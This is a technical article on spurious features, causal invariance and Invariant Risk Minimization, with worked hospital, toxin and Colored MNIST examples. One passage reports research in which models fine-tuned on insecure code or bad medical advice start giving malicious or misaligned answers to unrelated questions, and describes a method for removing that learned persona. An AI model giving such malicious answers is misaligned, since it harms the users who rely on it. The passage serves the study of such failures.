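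On another task, the label could mean either whether one sentence follows from another or whether the text came from a government document or fiction. When the two readings gave different answers, the base model went by the source of the text in 87.9% of cases, while the version tuned to follow instructions did so in 28.7%. Both models saw the same demonstrations. The tuned model probably behaved differently because people had trained it on tasks like the ones they usually care about. Here the model's preference does carry some information about what users want, which came from the people who did the tuning.

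These models were hard to steer against a strong preference. The tuned model kept sorting by sentiment even when the researchers told it to use punctuation or changed half of the examples so that only punctuation fitted. Current models follow instructions much better, but a person still has to write the instruction.

### Inferring causal direction from one dataset

Observational data can sometimes reveal which of two correlated variables is the cause, despite a common belief that it never can. This might seem to undermine the argument that training data alone cannot show which feature is spurious. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of altitude and temperature at weather stations. A person who saw only the two columns of numbers, without their names, could sometimes work out that altitude is the cause.

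One way to do it assumes that the effect is some function of the cause plus independent noise,

$$Y = f(X) + N, \qquad N \text{ independent of } X.$$

An analyst fits a curve that predicts $Y$ from $X$ and checks whether the errors are independent of $X$, then does the same with the variables swapped. If the errors are independent in only one direction, the analyst treats that direction as causal. For most functions and noise distributions, a curve with independent errors fits in at most one direction. The main exception is a straight line with bell-shaped noise, which is why reversing the arrows in the toxin example went undetected.

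These methods work to a degree. Mooij and colleagues tested several on 100 real pairs of variables where it is known which one causes the other. One of the best was right 63% of the time, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. *Latent Instrumental Variables as Priors in Causal Inference* (2020) later reported 83.2% on the same collection, with related pairs given less weight. Mooij and colleagues also assume that no third variable causes both, that the data weren't selected in a way that depends on both, and that the influence doesn't run both ways. Most disputes about spurious features are about whether one of these assumptions holds.

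For the two bits, the method fails even if its assumptions hold. *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2009) extends it to variables with a limited number of values, where adding noise to a bit means flipping it at random. If the label is a copy of the digit with a quarter of the values flipped, then the digit is equally a copy of the label with a quarter flipped, because both values of each variable are equally common. In such cases the procedure returns "I do not know".

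It could return an answer with unequal proportions, but only if a flip is equally likely for both values of the cause. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) calls additive noise "a very substantive assumption" and finds it less natural for discrete variables than for measurements with error. A labeler who mistakes high digits for low ones more often than the reverse would violate this assumption.

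Knowing the causal direction may not help much anyway. It was never in doubt in the pneumonia case, since dying of pneumonia doesn't give people a history of asthma. The hospital needed to know how much of the effect ran through intensive care, and what would happen without that care.

### What a pretrained model already knows

Developers now usually fine-tune a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text or images. Such a model may have learned that asthma is dangerous or that cows can stand on beaches, so the fine-tuning data is not the only source of information about which features are spurious.

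*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that training data alone cannot show which feature is spurious. It studies fine-tuning that teaches a model something unintended alongside the task. For example, models fine-tuned to write code with hidden security holes can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In an earlier experiment, this didn't happen when the same code was framed as educational, which suggests that the model picks up a malicious persona from how the examples were presented.

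Their method finds the unintended factor without anyone naming it. It fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and looks for the single strongest direction in the resulting change to the weights. This works if the factor pushes the weights the same way in every example while the task, being varied, pushes them in many directions. If $a$ measures how well the direction they find matches the true one, with 1 a perfect match, they prove that

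$$a \ge 1 - \frac{2m}{s\sqrt{k}} - O\left(\frac{v}{s\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the average strength of the unintended factor's push, $m$ the average strength of the task's push, $k$ the number of directions the task is spread over, $v$ a limit on how much the task's push varies between examples, and $n$ the number of examples. More data shrinks only the last term. The middle term is small if the task is complex or if the unintended push is much stronger than the task's. The researchers assume the second condition under the heading "spurious means surprising". Pretraining gives a model no basis for predicting that all code comes from somebody with bad intentions, so the model has to change a lot to fit that pattern.

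The method then fine-tunes the original model again and removes the part of each update that lies along the direction it found. On the insecure code, this eliminated the malicious answers and kept 98% of task performance. When the training data was bad medical advice, it cut misaligned answers to about a fifth.

This method succeeds in finding an unwanted feature without labels, but it relies on information from pretraining and on the assumption that surprising features are unwanted. The same fine-tuning data would give a different result with a model for which other features were surprising. A surprising feature can also be wanted. If a games company fine-tuned a model to speak as a villain, the method would remove the persona the company was trying to create. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give Spanish answers and to use capital letters. Both were odd habits for mathematics problems,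 and which one to suppress depended on what the researchers wanted.

The method can also miss a feature because it is common. A pretrained model has probably seen many cows on grass, so the link would not be surprising given its earlier training, and the method's guarantee would not apply. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds only under their assumptions. They advise developers to inspect the direction the method finds and make a "domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove it.

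A large language model could well help with that judgment. If asked about the asthma rule, it would probably suggest intensive care as the explanation, since the case is famous. But it would still need to be told whether the hospital meant to forecast deaths or to decide whom to admit, because the patient records don't contain that information.

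## How causal structure determines what stays stable

Knowledge of what causes what can supply some of the information that training data lack. As long as a change leaves the equation for the label alone, the label keeps the same relation to its causal parents. For two environments $e$ and $e'$, with $\mathrm{Pa}(Y)$ standing for the parents of the label $Y$,

$$P^{e}(Y \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)) = P^{e'}(Y \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)).$$

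This property, called causal invariance, holds under interventions on any variable except the label, including the label's parents. If a factory starts leaking a toxin, more people are exposed to a high dose, but a given dose still makes people as ill as before.

The equation holds for the complete set of parents. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, point out that it can fail for indirect causes, or for direct causes when one of them is missing. A feature can therefore cause the label and still be unstable. For example, a model of the pneumonia patients that includes their asthma but not their intensive care has an incomplete set of causes, and the relation it learns will change when the hospital admits different patients.

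### What moves between two hospitals

In the toxin example, exposure $X_1$ causes an illness $Y$, which causes a fever $X_2$. The exposure and the noise in the illness both have variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise in the fever has variance 1. Arjovsky and colleagues compare an environment where $\sigma^2$ is 10 with one where it is 20. The second could be a hospital whose patients vary more in how much toxin they were exposed to and in how they react to it.

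A developer can predict the illness from the exposure, from the fever or from both. With a single feature, the best coefficient is its covariance with the illness divided by its own variance. For the exposure, that is $\sigma^2/\sigma^2 = 1$. The fever is the illness plus independent noise, so its covariance with the illness is just the variance of the illness, $2\sigma^2$, and its coefficient is

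$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2 + 1}.$$

With both features, the developer knows $X_1$ and has only the noise in the illness, $N_Y$, left to estimate. The difference $X_2 - X_1$ equals $N_Y + N_2$, which is a slightly noisy reading of it. The best estimate shrinks this reading by a factor of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which gives

$$\hat{Y} = X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}(X_2 - X_1) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2.$$

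| Features used | Coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Squared error, $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Squared error, $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Fever | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Exposure and fever | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only the rule based on exposure alone keeps its coefficient, so the best rule stays the same even though its error doubles. It is also the only one of the three rules whose error stays bounded whatever happens to the fever. If every thermometer were stuck at a million, any rule that gave weight to the fever would make very large errors.

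The change in coefficients between these two hospitals hardly matters, though. A developer who used the first hospital's two-feature rule at the second would get an error of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the best possible rule and 20 for exposure alone. If instead only the thermometers got worse, the variance of their noise would have to rise from 1 to 12 before exposure alone did as well as the two-feature rule. Whether to drop fever therefore depends on how likely the thermometers are to get that much worse.

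### Searching for the parents

Someone who doesn't know the causal parents can try to find them by looking for invariance. This is the idea of Invariant Causal Prediction, the method that Peters and colleagues introduced. In its faster version, it works like this:

1. Choose a set of features. The empty set counts too.
2. Fit one regression of the label on those features, using the data from all environments.
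3. Compare the errors between environments. If their average or their spread differs by more than chance would explain, reject the set.
4. Do this for every possible set, and report only the features that belong to all the sets that survived.

The toxin example shows why we need the last step. Suppose we have unlimited data from two hospitals, and the equation for the illness is the same at both, with a noise variance of 10. The second hospital may have patients whose exposure varies more (a variance of 20 instead of 10), worse thermometers (a noise variance of 5 instead of 1), or both.

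| Set of features | Exposure varies more | Worse thermometers | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rejected | Survives | Rejected |
| Exposure | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Fever | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Exposure and fever | Survives | Rejected | Rejected |
| **Answer** | **Exposure** | **Nothing** | **Exposure** |

When only exposure varies more, the set with both features survives because the way the illness produces fever is unchanged. The fever is then stable without being a cause, and taking the intersection of the surviving sets removes it from the answer. When only the thermometers differ, the illness has the same distribution at both hospitals, so the empty set survives and the method identifies no causes.

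With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every feature the method returns is a true parent, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the user allows for each test. This holds because the set of true parents is one of the sets the method tests, and a valid test wrongly rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. If it isn't rejected, the intersection of the accepted sets can contain only true parents. But the method isn't guaranteed to find any parents, and with a single environment the correct answer is always the empty set, because there is no second environment to compare that could rule it out.

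In one real example that Peters and colleagues discuss, biologists disabled genes one at a time. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in those experiments than in undisturbed cells, which rules out the empty set of predictors. Once Peters and colleagues accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference. The method therefore returns YPL273W unless accounting for some set of genes without it also leaves no significant difference, in which case it returns nothing.

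The method is slow as well as cautious, because each additional feature doubles the number of sets. A table with 23 features has about eight million sets.

### Which changes the guarantee allows

Invariant Causal Prediction rejects every set of features when given the original pair of hospitals, with variances of 10 and 20. The noise in the illness differs between the hospitals, so even predictions from exposure alone have errors with a different spread in each. Peters and colleagues allow any change to the features, and the user doesn't have to know which features changed. They do not allow a change to the equation for the label, including its noise, or to a hidden variable that influences both the label and its causes.

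Arjovsky and colleagues are a little more permissive. They call an intervention valid if the causal diagram still has no loops, the average label for given values of its parents stays the same, and the variance around that average stays within a finite range. A leaking factory and a faulty thermometer are valid by either standard, while patients who react more variably are valid only by the looser one. A new severity scale and a treatment that makes the illness milder at the same exposure are valid by neither.

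Somebody has to assume that the changes between training and deployment don't intervene on the label. Peters and colleagues say that people can often verify this. That is reasonable for gene experiments, since the experimenters know which gene they disabled. For hospital records, it requires knowing about new drugs, diagnostic criteria and coding practices at every site. If the method rejects every set of features, that is a sign that the label's equation differed between the training environments or that a cause is missing, but the method can't detect these problems in an environment without labels.

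Social scientists have long doubted that causal relationships carry over so easily. Smaller classes seem to have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California, an example Nastl and Hardt use in a study described below. Class size may affect outcomes in both states, but by different amounts.

### Predicting causes from effects

In many tasks all the useful features are effects of the label. Predicting a cause from its effects is called anticausal prediction, and diagnosing a disease from its symptoms is the usual example. The label, here the disease, has no causal parents among the features, so a predictor restricted to causal parents would have no features to use and would give every patient the same answer.

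In this case, the relation in the other direction, from the disease to its symptoms, can stay stable. Suppose that at every hospital, a sign appears on 80% of chest X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without it (invented figures). At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the sign an 81% chance of having pneumonia. At the NIH's rate of 1.2%, the chance is only 9%, even though the disease produces the sign in the same way in both places. A developer who knows the pneumonia rate at a new hospital can correct for this difference without discarding the sign.

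When the features $X$ cause the label $Y$, a shift in the features leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ unchanged. When the label causes the features, a shift in how common each label is leaves $P(X \mid Y)$ unchanged. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) describe both patterns in *When Shift Happens* and note that both may fail if a hidden variable influences the features and the label.

People disagree about whether the pixels cause the label in image classification or the label causes the pixels, because they mean different things by "label". Some mean the annotation, which depends on the pixels. An annotator who looks at a photograph and types "cow" would have typed something else if somebody had edited the cow out. Others mean the animal itself, which causes the pixels because light reflected from it produced them.

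A model for camera-trap pictures can be trained to predict either the label annotators will type or the animal that was there. The choice makes little difference for a clear photograph but matters more for a blurred shape in a picture taken at night. If annotators see only the picture, the relation between picture and label should be the same at every site. The relation between picture and animal can vary, because the same blur is more likely to be a coyote where coyotes are common.

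Arjovsky and colleagues avoid drawing a causal diagram of pixels. They think causation happens between the real-world things the camera captured, and that invariant correlations in images can stand in for it. For some datasets, however, we know how the examples were generated. In Colored MNIST, the digit in each image is a cause of the label, and the colour is an effect of the label.

### Changing one thing in a text

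Causal direction also matters when a person already knows which feature the model should ignore. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) starts from a common test of language models, in which someone changes an irrelevant part of a text and sees whether the prediction changes. For example, a model that judges whether a restaurant review is positive should give the same answer when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food".

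They call the thing that should not matter $Z$, and write $X(z)$ for the text that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

Nobody can check this on ordinary data, because each text exists in only one version. But a counterfactually invariant predictor must also satisfy a condition that can be checked if the data include $Z$ or something close to it. The condition depends on how the data arose.

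Suppose first that the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film determines both the star rating and what the review says. Let $Z$ be the genre. The condition is that predictions are independent of genre among reviews with the same rating,

$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y.$$

Now suppose that the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and let $Z$ be the reviewer's sentiment. If some common cause links sentiment to votes, the condition is that predictions are independent of sentiment overall,

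$$f(X) \perp Z.$$

If the link instead comes from how somebody selected the reviews for the dataset, the first condition applies again, as long as sentiment has no other bearing on the votes. So even someone who gets the causal direction right needs to know why the label and the unwanted feature are associated.

The two conditions usually can't both hold. Suppose 60% of reviews of romantic comedies are positive, against 40% for horror films. A perfect predictor would call 60% of one group positive and 40% of the other, which violates the overall condition, so enforcing that condition would make the predictor less accurate. The perfect predictor does satisfy the conditional condition, because it gives the same answer for both genres among reviews with the same rating.

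The helpfulness votes show the opposite problem. Suppose that people who buy books write more cheerful reviews and also give out more votes, and that writing quality is unrelated to cheerfulness. We want a predictor that uses only writing quality. This predictor satisfies the overall condition. But among reviews that got many votes, a badly written one probably got them because it was about a book, so it is probably cheerful. Bad writing is therefore correlated with cheerfulness among these reviews, and the conditional condition would penalize the predictor for this correlation.

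Veitch and colleagues impose a condition by adding a penalty to the training objective. The overall penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between the two values of $Z$. The conditional penalty measures this difference separately for each label and sums the results. They fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, with each penalty at various strengths.

In one experiment, the researchers added the unwanted feature themselves. They assigned a random bit to each of a set of Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry, and changed common words to reveal it, for example by turning "the" into "thexxxxx". The model had to predict the review's score, which is a cause of the text, so the conditional penalty is the right one here. The bit matched the score in 30% of the training examples. When the researchers reversed the bit in each test review, the predicted label changed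 in as few as 1.4% of cases with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the overall penalty. Making the overall penalty strong enough to stabilize predictions reduced accuracy.

They also used the real sentiment of the reviews, with star rating as a proxy. The model had to predict either the helpfulness votes, which the text causes, or whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", which causes the text. To test the model, they replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap in both tasks. On the clothing task, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive than it was with no penalty.

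The results were similar when sentiment and label agreed 30% of the time in training but at other rates in the test sets. Ordinary models lost accuracy quickly as the rate moved away from 30%, and at 80% agreement the one predicting helpfulness did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty held up best, although they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

A third dataset, MNLI, consists of pairs of sentences. Annotators were given the first sentence and a label, and wrote a second sentence that contradicted the first, followed from it or did neither, depending on the label. Words such as "not" are much more common in the contradictions. Since the label came before the text, the conditional penalty should be the right one. It greatly improved accuracy on the group of examples where the model did worst and slightly lowered accuracy across all examples, whereas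 the overall penalty gave no improvement over ordinary training.

These experiments support the claim that the choice of penalty matters, but the researchers had already chosen sentiment, genre or negation as the thing to ignore, and they knew how the texts and labels had come about. Veitch and colleagues say explicitly that the analyst must judge whether a dependence is spurious, based on how the predictor will be used. Treating a dependence as spurious can also mean losing useful information. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write more detail, which makes the review more helpful in every setting, but a predictor that is invariant to sentiment can't use that information.

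When $Z$ is a protected attribute such as race or sex, fairness researchers call the overall condition demographic parity and the conditional one equalized odds. One could therefore use the causal structure to choose between them, but Veitch and colleagues leave open whether that would be ethically sound.

A similar condition, that a representation be independent of the data source for each label, can fail to make predictions stable across sources. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) gives a small counterexample in which a representation meets this condition and classifies two training sources perfectly, but fails on a third. It fails because the stable feature's distribution within each label differs across sources.

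### Sixteen tests of causal features

This suggests that a model restricted to causal features should generalize better to new settings. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables about people, with features such as age and occupation. In each task, they trained models on some groups of people and tested them on a held-out group.

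They sorted the features by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature. A larger set of "arguably causal" features also included those that only plausibly affect the label, or where the feature and the label may affect each other.

| Task | Held-out group | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
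|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $56,000 | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting for president | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Patients on Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy, or tied for it within the margin of error, both on the groups they had trained on and on the held-out group. Models that used the arguably causal features were more accurate than models that used only the causal ones in all 16 tasks. In 7 tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

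In 7 tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less between groups with all features than with causal features, so accepting the lower accuracy of causal features did not bring a smaller drop in return. Causal features gave a smaller drop only for deaths in hospital, because the model always predicted the more common answer.

Even features that are effects of the label, such as high blood pressure when the label is diabetes, were useful. Five tasks had such features, and adding them to the causal features improved accuracy on the held-out group in all five. Used alone, they were about as good as a constant guess on the training groups, and in two tasks they did extremely badly on the held-out group.

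Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random sets of features in each of 14 tasks to see whether any did better than using all the features. Some did in only one task, which was predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. The sets that did better all left out a causal feature, the skill that the question tests, which plainly affects whether the student gets the answer right but also varies a lot between schools.

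Automatic searches for causes did not help either. Invariant Causal Prediction found parents in only one of the six tasks where the researchers could run it. The PC algorithm, an older method based on tests of independence, found parents in 4 of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it identified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause, though that is surely a result of being unemployed. However, a later version of *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) reports that in four of six datasets, a rule-learning method that looks for invariance selected more of Nastl and Hardt's causal features than its ordinary counterpart did.

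### Why using everything won

The causal sets fell far short of the complete sets of parents that the theory requires. For income, the four causal features were age, sex, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and working hours counted only as arguably causal, because money can also pay for college or let people work less. A model without those three leaves out much of what determines a person's pay. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their strict selection may exclude real parents, so they also made a larger set that includes the arguably causal features.

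The larger selection is the better test, and there the evidence is weaker. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from the drop with all features. Slides from 2026 by Reddy and colleagues give accuracies on held-out groups for the three kinds of feature set, in percent:

| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
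| Ordinary neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| GroupDRO (minimizes the worst group's error) | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| IRM | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| VREx (evens out error between environments) | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

The arguably causal features perform slightly better for three of the five methods. The strict selection performs much worse than the others, so most of the loss seems to come from leaving out likely causes. The results are therefore good evidence against selecting causes very cautiously, but only weak evidence against using all the parents.

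*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the three tasks where causal features had done worst. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, such as race and place of birth when predicting income, had some of the least stable relations to the label, while many of the non-causal features were almost perfectly stable. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the features were sorted wrongly or that hidden variables interfered, and they object that nobody checked the causal features for stability before using them. However, if someone has to measure a feature's stability before trusting it, the selection is reliable because of the measurement more than the causal knowledge.

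They also built an artificial example in which causal features win:

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ stands for several non-causal features, and $s$ is 1 in training. If $s$ is still 1 at test time, using all the features works better. If $s$ becomes $-1$, using $x$ alone works better. This shows that reversing a relation hurts models that rely on it. The example has less to do with causes, because $\mathbf{r}$ appears in the equation that produces the label. If that were a structural equation, $\mathbf{r}$ would be a parent of the label, and the reversal would be an intervention on the label.

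Reddy and colleagues blame hidden variables that influence both the features and the label, and that differ between environments. In an artificial example of Simpson's paradox, the label rises with a feature inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. IRM and two similar methods behaved much like the pooled regression. Adding a feature that carries information about the hidden variable brought the predictions closer to the truth, even though that feature did not cause the label.

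This explanation fits the results Nastl and Hardt got when they removed features one at a time. In the income task, accuracy on the held-out group fell when they removed marital status or insurance through an employer, which probably indicate a person's economic situation. In the task of predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, accuracy fell when they removed the hospital's identity, perhaps because hospitals serve populations with different risks. The pneumonia models failed in Indiana because they could use the same kind of feature. Knowing the hospital still helped in the sepsis task because the held-out patients differed in how long they had been in intensive care, not in where they were treated.

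Some newer evidence favours causal guidance. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal diagram to construct new features from a table. On American census data, its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their performance when they moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A rival method based only on correlations did worse than the unprocessed features in two of the three tests. But CAFE uses the diagram to decide how to combine features, and the comparison is with other ways of constructing them, so the results do not show that a developer should discard non-causal features.

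### Ordinary targets and worst cases

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory behind causal features. Under its assumptions, a predictor that uses the causal parents has the smallest possible worst-case error,

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big],$$

where $Q$ ranges over every distribution that interventions on the features could produce, however extreme. This makes it a kind of insurance. Using exposure alone protects a hospital against thermometers stuck at a million, but the hospital pays for that protection in accuracy even if the thermometers keep working.

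The held-out groups in the 16 tasks were ordinary targets, such as another part of the country or people with a different level of education. Many relations change only a little between such groups, so a feature that would fail in the worst case can still be useful. Nastl and Hardt's simulations support this. They shifted different parts of an artificial system by increasing amounts, and using all features worked best unless the shift was strong and changed only the effects of the label.

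Strong shifts do happen outside simulations. In one case that Nastl and Hardt describe, researchers trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. The models got much worse in 2008, when a new computer system changed how the hospital recorded measurements. Models held up surprisingly well if experts had first grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts, so that different records of the same bodily quantity counted as one feature. The experts could do this without deciding what causes death.

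A few labeled examples from the target can replace some of the guesswork. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study a developer who has plenty of data from one population and a little from the population where the model will be used. Causal knowledge narrows the choice to a list of feature sets that might be invariant, and the new examples help to choose among them. For linear models, with enough data from the first population and some limits on how different the two are, the number of new examples required is roughly

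$$n \approx \frac{\log(\text{number of candidate sets})}{\Delta},$$

up to a constant, where $\Delta$ is the gap in target error between the best set and its nearest rival. Kostin and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably do better with substantially fewer. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the target is very different. When the gap is small, choosing the wrong set does little harm anyway.

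Their example is a model for skin cancer with two causes and two groups of symptoms. The new patients have a different skin tone, which is known to change the first group of symptoms but may or may not change the second. If it doesn't change the second group, the best stable predictor uses that group along with the causes, and a developer who kept only the causes would lose accuracy for no benefit. If it does, only the causes are safe to use. Labeled cases from the new patients could show which is true. Without them, somebody who understands the disease has to judge.

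## Invariant Risk Minimization: learning the answer from several environments

Arjovsky and colleagues designed Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) for a developer who has training data from several environments but no labeled cases from the target and no expert to say which features to trust. The method looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment and drops the rest, so nobody has to name the spurious feature. It assumes that a relation that varies across the training environments will probably vary again.

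In one version of the cow example, Arjovsky and colleagues imagine pictures from two countries, with 80% of the cows standing on green pasture in the first and 90% in the second. Grass is a good clue in both countries, but not equally good, and IRM uses this difference. Ordinary training can't, because developers usually pool their data and shuffle it. The handwritten digits behind MNIST, for example, came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had a similar mix of writers. This makes the two sets more alike, but it discards the information about what stays the same across writers.

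### What counts as an invariant predictor

IRM divides a model into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the raw input into a summary, and a classifier $w$ turns the summary into a prediction. The whole predictor, written $w \circ \Phi$, is invariant if the same classifier is the best possible one for that summary in every environment $e$,

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e,$$

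where $R^e$ is the risk in environment $e$. For the usual loss functions, this means that the average label for a given value of the summary is the same in every environment where that value occurs.

Suppose the pooled data in the earlier two-bit example come from two environments of equal size. The colour matches the label 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other, while the digit matches it 75% of the time in both. The table gives the chance that the label is $+1$.

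| What the representation keeps | Colour at 90% | Colour at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| The digit, when it is $+1$ | 75% | 75% |
| The colour, when it is $+1$ | 90% | 80% |
| Both, when both are $+1$ | 96% | 92% |
| Both, when the digit is $+1$ and the colour $-1$ | 25% | 43% |

Only the digit alone and the empty representation pass. The empty one is useless for prediction, so IRM also asks for low error:

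$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e.$$

This selects the digit. The colour is more accurate in both environments, but the constraint rules it out.

This problem is hard to solve directly because one optimization problem is nested inside another. To check a single candidate for $\Phi$, the developer has to find the best classifier for it in each environment. When $\Phi$ is a neural network, it changes at every training step, so the developer would have to repeat that search each time.

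### From the objective to IRMv1

The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty. Training minimizes the error plus $\lambda$ times a measure of how far the classifier is from optimal in each environment. The penalty doesn't enforce strict invariance, because training can allow some instability if it improves accuracy. Somebody has to choose $\lambda$, and setting it to zero makes IRMv1 the same as ERM.

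Arjovsky and colleagues measure how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment with the gradient, which is how quickly the error would change if $w$ changed. The gradient falls smoothly to zero as the model approaches the right answer. The distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment is a more obvious measure, but it can grow as the model improves. In the toxin example, suppose the representation passes on the exposure unchanged and multiplies the fever by $c$. As $c$ shrinks towards zero, the model relies less on fever, as we want, but the best classifier gives the shrunken fever an ever larger weight to compensate. The distance therefore grows, and drops to zero only when $c$ is exactly zero. The paper derives the gradient penalty for linear classifiers, so the method no longer tests whether a nonlinear classifier would do better in some environment. The penalty also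 isn't convex, so training can end at different solutions depending on where it starts.

The last step is to fix the classifier. Doubling the representation and halving the classifier leaves every prediction the same, so $w$ can take any value other than zero if $\Phi$ adjusts to it. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear predictors a single number is enough, and they set it to 1. The representation then outputs the prediction itself, and the objective becomes

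$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The gradient shows whether multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in that environment. If it would, the model is underconfident or overconfident there.

In the two-bit example, with half the squared error as the loss, a model that predicts 0.7 times the colour has a gradient of $-0.07$ in the environment where colour is more reliable and $+0.07$ in the other. Its predictions are too small in the first and too large in the second. No multiple of the colour except zero brings both gradients to zero, whereas a model that predicts 0.5 times the digit has a gradient of zero in both. However, the digit model's total error is 0.75, against 0.51 for the colour model, and the colour model's penalty is only $0.0098\lambda$. The digit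 model therefore has a lower IRMv1 objective than this colour model only when $\lambda$ is above about 24.

Fixing the classifier makes the test much weaker. The full definition requires the average label to match across environments at every value of the summary, whereas IRMv1 checks only one number per environment. A model can pass when its predictions are too cautious on some inputs and too confident on others, if these errors balance. Even a model that always predicts zero passes, although its high error normally rules it out. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether predictors that aren't invariant could satisfy both parts of the objective, and Kamath and colleagues later found some that do.

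### How many environments, and how different

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem, for linear models, about when a relation that is constant across the training environments stays constant in new ones. It assumes that the label is a linear function of some stable variables, plus noise that is independent of them and averages zero. The developer sees only a linear mixture of these variables and other, unstable ones, which may be related to the noise in any way. Some linear formula must be able to recover the stable variables from the mixture. If the training environments are also numerous and diverse enough, a linear representation that gives an invariant predictor in all of them gives one in every environment that fits the assumptions. Unlike the guarantee for Invariant Causal Prediction, which it builds on, the theorem doesn't require normally distributed noise or particular kinds of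 intervention.

The number of training environments has to be greater than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ the number of independent quantities that the representation keeps. With ten inputs, a representation that keeps one quantity needs 20 environments, while one that keeps five needs 8. The images in the Colored MNIST experiment have 14 by 14 pixels in two colour channels, which makes 392 inputs, so a linear representation that kept one quantity would need 784 environments. The experiment used two. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic for this reason, and say that in practice two environments are often enough.

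The environments also have to differ while preserving the stable relation. Two random halves of one dataset don't help because they have the same distribution. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but it can also destroy the stable relation. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that environments almost never align exactly enough to violate the diversity condition, but with limited data, environments that are merely similar can also cause problems.

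Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure the diversity of environments by how far the averages of the unstable features move between them. If the averages don't move at all, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are stable. In one class of problems, the data required grows with the inverse square of this distance, so halving the distance quadruples the data. A few diverse environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. The differences must also affect every unstable feature. For example, camera-trap sites with different scenery but identical cameras can't show whether a quirk of the camera is a stable feature.

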